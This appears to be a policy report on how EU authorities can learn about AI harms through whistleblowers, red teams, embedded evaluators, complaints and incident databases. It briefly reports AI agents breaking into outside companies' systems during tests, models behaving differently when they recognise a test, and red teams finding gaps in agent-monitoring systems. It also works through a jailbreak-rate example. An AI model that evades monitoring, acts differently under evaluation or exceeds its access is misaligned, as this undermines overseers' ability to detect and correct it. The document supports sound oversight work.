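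The Office can then compare the engineer's claim with the records. The editing history should show who changed the label, when, and what reason they gave. The employers' logs should show whether the women had similar qualifications. If the gap disappeared once analysts compared similar applicants, "minor" was the right label and the engineer had seen only part of the analysis. Confirmation from another employee adds little if that employee heard the story from her.

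The Office should open a formal case if the alleged facts, once confirmed, would breach a rule already in force, and if either the documents support the tip or only the company's records could settle it. It needs less evidence when the tool is still screening applicants, because more women may lose an interview with each week of delay. If another authority is responsible, the Office should pass on the substance without details that could identify the engineer. It should also explain its decision to her within three months, because without an adequate response by then, she may be free to take her evidence to a newspaper and keep her protection.

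### Trade secrets, mistakes and lawful dangers

AI companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret. A document showing that a company skipped a safety test may also describe how it trains its models, which competitors would like to know. The Directive therefore lets whistleblowers disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to reveal a breach and serves the public interest. It also preserves lawyer-client confidentiality and excludes some national security matters.

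Whistleblowers cannot always tell which document an authority will need, and some may take far more than necessary as a precaution. The AI Office's inbox helps because a person can describe the problem first and send a particular record only if the Office asks for it. Secrecy is therefore a weak argument against reporting to an authority, though a stronger one against disclosure to the press, since nobody can make a published training method secret again.

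Mistaken and malicious reports can also do harm. An employee may misunderstand a test result, or invent a scandal after a bad performance review. The Directive does not protect people who knowingly report false information, but authorities still have to identify those reports. Suppose an authority receives 50 tips, of which 10 are correct, and its first check of the documents supports 90% of the correct tips and 10% of the others. It would open 13 cases, 9 of them justified. The check would spare 36 companies a needless investigation but miss one real breach.

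Experience in finance suggests that acting on whistleblower reports can be worthwhile. Koivula and Koch report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. That programme pays successful informants, which the EU Directive does not require, so the AI Office should not expect as many tips.

A harder objection is that the Directive protects reports of breaches, while some dangerous conduct is legal. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar problem, because OpenAI blamed an unreleased model that the EU's rules may not cover. Whistleblowers could still argue that the Directive protects them. It covers attempts to get around the purpose of a law, and Article 55 requires providers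 of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, so skipping a test could itself be a breach if the model is already on the market.

The federal bill avoids this problem by protecting warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. US law has used the same test for federal employees for decades, although critics could reasonably fear that it would cover every disagreement about whether a model is safe enough to release. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, but the word "specific" excludes a general belief that AI is dangerous. An email saying that nobody is monitoring a particular model during a particular test would probably qualify.

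## Findings from red teams and outside evaluators

Red teams and outside evaluators can find faults that nobody at an AI company has noticed. Red teams deliberately try to make an AI system fail, while outside evaluators test a company's models or check its safety claims. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

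A supervisor would want to know about gaps in monitoring, because an agent could exploit them without being detected. But such a gap harms nobody by itself, so it is not a serious incident under the AI Act.

### Why a test finding is not an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish flaws, which are conditions of a system, from incidents, which are events that harmed someone or could have. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb when the request is phrased as a poem has a flaw, even if nobody has tried it yet. If only a tester sees the answer, the event is not even a near miss, because the tester did not intend to build a bomb.

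A test can itself cause an incident, as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. If a test causes no incident, its findings show only what could happen, and the duties to report harm do not apply.

The provider may still have to act on a red team's finding. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to review and update their risk assessment throughout the system's life, so a provider cannot ignore a report of a risk it had missed. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the market surveillance authority, even before any harm occurs. Both duties take effect only when the postponed high-risk rules do.

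### How a finding can reach a supervisor

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to document the tests. Providers record the results in the model's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. A worrying result could therefore stay in the provider's files until the Office asks for it.

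Signatories to the Code of Practice must disclose more. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report that describes their evaluations and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. They must update the report if they later have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their explanation. A red team's finding can require an update even if no one has been hurt. But the signatory decides whether the finding is serious enough, so a company that dismisses it as unrealistic might not send an update.

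Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the AI Office without relying on the provider. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission may then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to.

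The panel's alerts may include information it has gathered itself, so an outside researcher could bring it a finding. But the researcher has no right to an alert, and one embarrassing chatbot answer would hardly amount to a concrete risk at EU level. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools they need for AI agents. Alerts help a little because experts can raise concerns between official checks, but the experts still need access to evidence.

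Under Article 60, a provider that tests a high-risk Annex III system on real people before release, outside a regulatory sandbox, needs the market surveillance authority to approve its test plan. The provider normally needs the participants' informed consent and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If it identifies a serious incident, it must report the incident under Article 73. It must also reduce the danger immediately, or suspend or end the test.

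Suppose a software company tests its new CV tool in-house on 5,000 old applications and finds that it ranks women too low. The company has no incident to report. If it finds the same bias in a trial with real applicants, and many women have already missed out on interviews because of it, the company may have to report within fifteen days. If recruiters reversed the rankings in time, the company could reasonably argue that no breach occurred.

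### What access evaluators now have

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot judge those risks.

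On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff now have what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive had committed to such access in September and called on other developers to do the same. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

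On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the public may learn less from its work.

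The terms for three of the teams show how much the arrangements differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
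| Company's control over publication | No veto, but can require redactions in preset categories | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluator's right to comment | Can say whether it considers redactions justified | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

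Anthropic's preset categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. OpenAI can also request delays to publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. One limit applies to what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

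These terms are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and the company's sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The second restriction continues in the limit on Transluce. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an internal-only model, the public will not read about it, even though such models can cause harm before release. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of management, but it is not a public authority.

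*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce's description of its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee supports this argument.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The terms Anthropic published a month later do not resolve his objection about authority, because METR still depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot remove those inspectors.

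In August 2026, Anthropic was assembling transcripts of model tests to share with METR when it found a set that its own search for break-ins had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the set contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic found it without outside help, but might have taken longer if nobody outside the company had asked for the transcripts.

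### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It supports its conclusion with eight claims about what the models could do in secret, the likely effects of training, and whether safeguards would stop a dangerous model in time.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had been engaged before the October agreement and did not have the new access.

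The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

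The most useful detail for a supervisor is that the conclusion METR shares with Anthropic rests on limited abilities. Such a conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable model, so the supervisor would need to ask what has changed since July.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR had extensive access to unpublished data. Anthropic let it state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

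On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's research assessment. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster (White, 2026). She accepted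 that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Deeper access therefore gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but left readers less able to check them. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the risk under discussion. As with whistleblowers' documents, it is a weaker reason to withhold information from an authority. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from model providers and must protect their trade secrets.

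### Disclosing flaws found by independent researchers

Most people who find a flaw in a chatbot have no contract with its maker. Security researchers who find a software vulnerability often use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the vulnerability, and then publish. The same procedure can work for AI, with some changes.

A useful report lets the provider reproduce the flaw, so researchers should include the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, the date, and the number of attempts and successes. They should also describe the possible harm and list any other models on which the method worked.

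Researchers also need legal protection, because testing safeguards can break a chatbot's terms of use. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice prohibits signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators over their tests and findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. The measure is part of the rules on evaluators' access to models, so a student who tests a public chatbot without applying for access cannot be sure of being covered.

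The time a company gets to fix a fault before it is made public is a compromise, because early publication can help attackers, but without a deadline the company can leave the fault in place. Under the Code, a signatory's policy cannot delay or block an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary. In its policy on vulnerabilities in its systems, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, asks researchers not to publicise details while it works on a fix, and directs AI safety issues to separate channels.

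OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its policy for those cases does not commit to strict publication dates, and in certain circumstances the company may inform response centres or the public without the vendor's consent. Researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models might reasonably ask for similar freedom.

A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models. For ordinary software vulnerabilities, the NIS2 Directive requires each Member State to appoint a computer security response team as a coordinator, which can help identify and contact the affected companies. A prompt that makes chatbots give dangerous advice does not fit neatly into that system, so the researcher may have to write to each provider separately, and any provider left out will not know to fix the flaw. A coordinator for AI flaws could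 send the method to every affected provider in confidence and set a single publication date.

The coordinator should probably not be the authority that imposes fines. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because companies are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. An AI coordinator would still need a rule for referring a flaw that a provider refuses to repair.

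### Eighteen harmful answers in 600 attempts

Suppose an outside red team tries 600 times to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, and succeeds 18 times. The success rate is 3%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 600) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

The data are therefore consistent with a rate between about 1.6% and 4.4%, but only for attempts like these, made under the same conditions.

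The attempts may not have been independent. If the team used 30 prompts 20 times each, one prompt could have produced all 18 successes. The average success rate would still be 3%, but anyone who found that prompt would get the instructions about 90% of the time.

If the successes were spread evenly instead, persistence would matter more. With a 3% chance on each try, a user has about a 50% chance of at least one success after 23 attempts, and about 95% after 100. A provider could reduce that risk considerably by suspending accounts after five refused requests, but a test of the model alone would not show the reduction.

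The rate in ordinary use depends on how often people ask for bomb-making instructions, because the 3% applies only to such attempts. If the chatbot has 5 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 includes an attempt comparable to the red team's, there would be 50 attempts a day and, at 3%, one or two harmful answers. If the product has a filter that the red team switched off, and the filter blocks nine in ten such answers, about one a week would get through. These estimates don't account for how many people would follow the instructions or whether the instructions were correct.

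If the grading was done by a program that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, about 12 of the 18 answers marked harmful would actually be harmless, so an expert should read all 18. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low rate of harmful answers in a test may understate the risk in real use.

A supervisor should not use a single failure rate as its threshold for acting, because some failures are much more serious than others. A 3% rate of rude answers needs little attention, while one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could justify questions the same day. In the bomb example, the supervisor should first ask for the results of each prompt, the version and safeguards tested, and the 18 answers. It should ask for more information if one prompt works reliably, if the answers add significantly to what a search engine would provide,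 or if the method also gets past the product's safeguards.

The AI Office should also compare the red team's result with what the provider told it earlier. Suppose the provider had reported that such attacks succeed less than 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the red team should have succeeded about three times in 600 independent attempts, and the chance of 18 or more successes would be far below one in a million. Either the two tests used different methods or the provider's estimate was wrong. A signatory should explain which, and update its report if its case for acceptable risk depended on the estimate.

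The provider can then search its logs for similar requests. If a real user received the instructions and someone was hurt as a result, the provider has found a possible serious incident, and the reporting deadlines apply.

After a repair, the provider will want to show that the rate of harmful answers has fallen. If the original prompts produce none in 600 attempts, the model may have learned only to refuse those prompts. The red team should therefore write new prompts that the provider has not seen. If 600 independent attempts with these also produce no harmful answers, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate for this kind of attack is below about 0.5%.

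## User complaints and public incident records

A provider's monitoring data and staff reports can miss a harmful reply in a private conversation, and red teams test only the situations they think of. Sidhu and colleagues point out that finding an incident with diffuse effects can depend entirely on reports from the people it harmed. Those people can complain to a supervisory authority under the AI Act, go to court, or tell a journalist, whose article may be added to a public incident database.

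### Who may complain, and about what

Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the EU AI Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. Complainants need no specific interest or legal standing, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*. A rejected job applicant can therefore complain about a CV tool, as can a charity or a competitor of the tool's maker. Under the European Commission's *Recital 170*, this right leaves other remedies intact, so the applicant could also sue the employer for discrimination.

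A complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and harm alone is not a breach. Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the applicant would struggle to name a provision that the CV tool has broken. Other provisions already apply, including a ban since 2 December 2026 on certain AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. According to the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban can cover a system whose provider lacks adequate measures to correct "observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores its users' reports could therefore be in breach.

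Complaints about most AI systems go to national authorities. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Commission offers an online form, which asks for the complainant's name, the country and a detailed description. Latvijas Banka lists consumers, companies and public interest organisations among the form's possible users. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the form's page lists fewer exceptions to the Office's remit than the law does. The page omits those for systems provided by banks, police and border authorities, so a bank's customer could easily complain to the wrong supervisor. The Office can forward such a complaint if the customer agrees.

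Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model have a separate right to complain about the model's provider. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, their complaint must include the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and their reasons for suspecting a breach. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which cover technical documentation, copyright, incident reporting and the assessment of systemic risks. The maker of a CV tool could use the channel if its supplier refused to share the technical information it is required to provide.

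That company might still not complain. It has to sign the complaint, and PPC Land reports that the supplier can get access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. A small company that cannot easily switch to another model risks a lot by complaining.

The general form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the other form is open only to companies that build on a model. Parents who suspect that a model's provider breached Article 55 by not reporting their child's death therefore cannot use either form to make that allegation. They can still write to the Commission. They can also complain about the chatbot as an AI system, but that complaint must be about a different breach, such as violating the Act's ban on harmfully exploiting a person's age.

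### What the authority has to do

Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its market surveillance and to handle them under its own procedures. It sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision. Steptoe describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those under other EU laws, such as the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if a data protection authority doesn't respond within three months. The AI Office promises a reference number, confidential treatment and a notice if the complaint is outside its remit, but does not say on its page whether it will tell complainants the outcome.

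This light duty is defensible because an authority that had to investigate and decide every complaint might have little time left for the serious ones. But people who never hear back are less likely to complain again, and the authority then loses information it needs.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a way to follow up on complaints. Under Article 75a(2), the Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens an investigation into a system it supervises. After an Article 85 complaint, it may use its powers before that point, for example to ask the provider for documents. A single user can rarely prove that a system breaks the law, so early questions help the Office find out whether there is anything to investigate.

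### From scattered complaints to a warning

An authority that receives hundreds of complaints about a chatbot first needs common categories, so that staff can recognise similar harms described in different words. For example, one parent might write that the chatbot "talked my son into cutting himself", and another that it "made her illness worse". Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. Users can usually describe the harm but not the technical cause, so the authority should classify complaints by harm first and add the cause later. Sidhu and colleagues also note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so two staff members should label a sample separately and compare their results.

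The next step is to find duplicates. Say that 30 of the 430 complaints are copies, and that 18 of these repeat one widely shared story about self-harm. Removing the copies lowers the share of complaints that mention self-harm from 7% (30 of 430) to 3% (12 of 400). If two relatives write separately about the same death, the authority should count one event but keep both letters, because each may contain facts that the other lacks.

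Reviewers should read complaints in order of severity. They should read a credible report of a death the same day, without waiting for a statistical pattern, while complaints about lost chat histories can wait. Complaints involving ongoing danger or irreversible harm should also get priority. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of sorting AI incidents, so two authorities may rank the same complaint very differently.

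### Twelve complaints about self-harm

The authority needs a baseline to judge whether 12 complaints is a high number. Suppose it also holds 10,000 complaints about other chatbots, 60 of which mention self-harm.

| | Mention self-harm | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

Drug-safety analysts use the proportional reporting ratio to spot side effects that come up unusually often in reports about one medicine. Here the ratio is

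(12 / 400) / (60 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.6% = 5.

At the other chatbots' share, the authority would have expected only two or three such complaints. A common rule of thumb in drug safety treats a ratio of at least 2, from at least three cases, as a possible signal if chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/12 − 1/400 + 1/60 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.31,

which gives a 95% range for the ratio of about 2.7 to 9.2. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the authority should look into the chatbot.

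But the calculation divides by complaints, not by users or conversations, so the result does not mean that the chatbot is five times as dangerous. If this chatbot has 20 million users and the others have 100 million, both groups produce 0.6 self-harm complaints per million users. In that case, the ratio is 5 only because this chatbot's users complain less about everything else. They send 20 complaints per million users in total, compared with 100 for the others.

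The ratio can also hide a real problem. If a billing error prompts another 1,600 people to complain about this chatbot, the share of complaints about self-harm falls to 12 of 2,000 and the ratio drops to 1, even though the chatbot's replies haven't changed. The authority should therefore repeat the calculation without billing complaints.

Even a count per user would not measure how often harm occurs. Most people who suffer harm may never complain, and a news story can prompt many people to complain at once. A chatbot sold as a companion may attract more people who were already at risk. Some of the 12 complainants may be objecting that the chatbot refused to talk about self-harm. The authority should read all 12 complaints, then ask the provider how many conversations mentioned self-harm and how the chatbot replied.

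### Two public databases

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both group articles about the same event under one title, but they select events differently. Mengesha and colleagues give their sizes as of mid-2026:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | News articles that contributors submit | News articles from a commercial-style news intelligence platform |
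| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that could plausibly lead to it |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD's monitor has six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but these can include duplicates and articles about general trends as well as separate harmful events. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can create a second entry. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but 123 named volunteers sent in 84% of its submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what they read.

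Both databases share the biases of the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions for an incident to appear. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is much more likely to appear than harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

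An authority can still use these records to learn the details of events and to notice a kind of harm that nobody has yet complained about. Counting the records, after removing duplicates, also gives a reasonable minimum for the number of harmful events.

### What raw counts hide

The count can be a badly misleading measure of change. Mengesha and colleagues tested this for incidents in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, thoughts of suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, comparing 2024 with 2025.

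In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to somewhere between about 10,000 and 110,000. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that each covered many users or chatbots, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

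The researchers then made their own estimate, starting from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed, based on OpenAI's test results, that chatbots gave an undesired response in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

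On these assumptions, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing but harm per use is falling. Their other categories are "escalating", when harm per use rises and use does not fall, "concentrating", when fewer people face a greater risk, and "receding", when neither measure is getting worse. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave "mitigating" a weight of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with the remaining 32% unclassifiable.

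The method is a clear improvement on counting headlines, but the fall in the harmful share comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the researchers applied to every other chatbot. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so 4 million is probably too high. If other chatbots improved more slowly than ChatGPT, the share fell by less than estimated. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable figure by May 2026.

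The researchers also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but could not classify either trend because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported.

### Phases from public health

Public-health agencies also have to act on incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used broad phases, such as acceleration and decline, to decide which measures to take. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six phases for a type of AI harm. At first there is no evidence that the harm has occurred. It then occurs rarely, and may go on to expand rapidly. It can become endemic, meaning persistently common, with separate phases for endemic harms without effective controls and those with them. In the last phase, controls have made the harm rare. Early phases call for monitoring, and later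 ones for stronger measures such as mandatory reporting and audits.

To find the phase, the researchers correct incident counts for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention, as far as the data allow, then look for lasting shifts. They tested this method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days.

The AI Incident Database was a poor substitute for the official reports. From January 2019 to February 2025, it recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. The researchers also used each source to assign a phase to each month, and the phases agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The mismatch may be partly because the database also covers incidents outside California.

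Incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles appeared to fall. The researchers take this as a sign that the counts reflect growth in driving rather than worsening safety. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with statistics as one input. To illustrate, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out turning points, such as the robotaxi company Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. Two of these turning points matched important shifts in the official data. But they had already analysed those data, so an independent panel might do less well.

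Their other case was deepfakes, for which no official count exists. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, and estimated the use of deepfake tools from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight software projects. Raw counts rose sharply in 2023, but the figures adjusted for estimated use had already shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The shift remained when they changed their assumptions.

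The label they gave it is less well supported. Their rules classified the period since 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but they changed this to unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. That judgement is sensible, but the two labels call for different responses, so an authority that used such phases would need to publish its reasons whenever it overrode the rules. Bookmarks are also a weak measure of use, since one person with one tool can make thousands of deepfakes.

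### The state suits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can also make users' experiences public. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

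OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a complaint form or a news article. A court can order a company to hand over chat records and internal safety discussions, and each side can challenge the other's account. But the evidence may never become public, because many cases settle first. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite.

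The number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. Families are more likely to sue if they have found the conversations and can get a lawyer, and one well-known case can encourage others. A suit filed in 2026 may also concern a conversation from 2024, so a database that dates the harm by the news report will show a rise in the wrong year.

The states' main allegation concerns how OpenAI presented its product, so they might win without proving how often ChatGPT harms people. To judge the individual cases, a court would need to know which version each person used and what protections it had at the time. According to OpenAI figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues, the share of undesired responses in difficult conversations about suicide fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025, so protections that work today would not show that an earlier version was safe.

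## Investigating a provider and ordering correction

An authority that receives an incident report has to check the provider's account, stop the fault from harming more people, and warn other countries where the same product is in use. Its powers depend on whether the report concerns a system supervised by national authorities, a system supervised by the AI Office, or a general-purpose model. The Commission reads the dates to mean that providers do not yet have to report incidents involving high-risk systems, so the cases below are invented.

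### The first seven days

Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act gives the market surveillance authority seven days from receiving a report to take "appropriate measures". It refers to Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product checks. Under that article, authorities must ban products that pose a risk likely and harmful enough to need rapid intervention or, if nothing else would remove the risk, have them withdrawn or recalled.

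Seven days is rarely long enough to find out why an AI system failed, so the first measure will usually be limited, such as demanding the logs, telling customers to double-check the output, or suspending one version. The Portuguese authority received the report on the emergency-dispatch software on Monday 6 March 2028, so it had until 13 March. A recall would have added nothing, because the company had already returned every customer to version 4.1. The authority could confirm this with the ambulance service and ask for the saved copy of version 4.2.

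If the report concerns a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies. Under Article 77, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these bodies get the provider's documents through that authority, which must request them from the provider if necessary. The Omnibus's preamble says the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly.

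This division of work suits a case like the discriminatory CV filter, because the equality body knows discrimination law and the market surveillance authority knows how to examine software. But the authority only has to respond "without undue delay", so a slow authority could hold up the equality body's case for months.

### Warning other countries

National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Under Article 73(11), they follow the procedure in the general law on product checks, which uses the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. Authorities in other countries can then look for the same product there. An official in Madrid could ask Spanish dispatch centres whether they use version 4.2 without waiting for the Portuguese investigation to end.

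Suppose twelve centres use that version, and each makes a dangerous error about once every 60 days. Together they make one every five days, so about six more errors occur if a warning arrives a month late.

The warning is weaker for systems under the AI Office. Article 73(11) does not apply to reports about them, which makes sense because the Office is part of the Commission and does not need to notify itself. But outside the provider's home country, the Office has to notify national authorities only before it restricts the system on their markets. Until then, authorities in other countries where the system is in use may hear nothing. Ideally, the Office would warn every country concerned even when it does not have to.

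In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. Marcelin also cites researchers who expect the AI Act's largely national enforcement to be uneven.

### What the provider must do without an order

Article 20 applies even if nobody has suffered harm, unlike the duty to investigate and correct a serious incident. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative.

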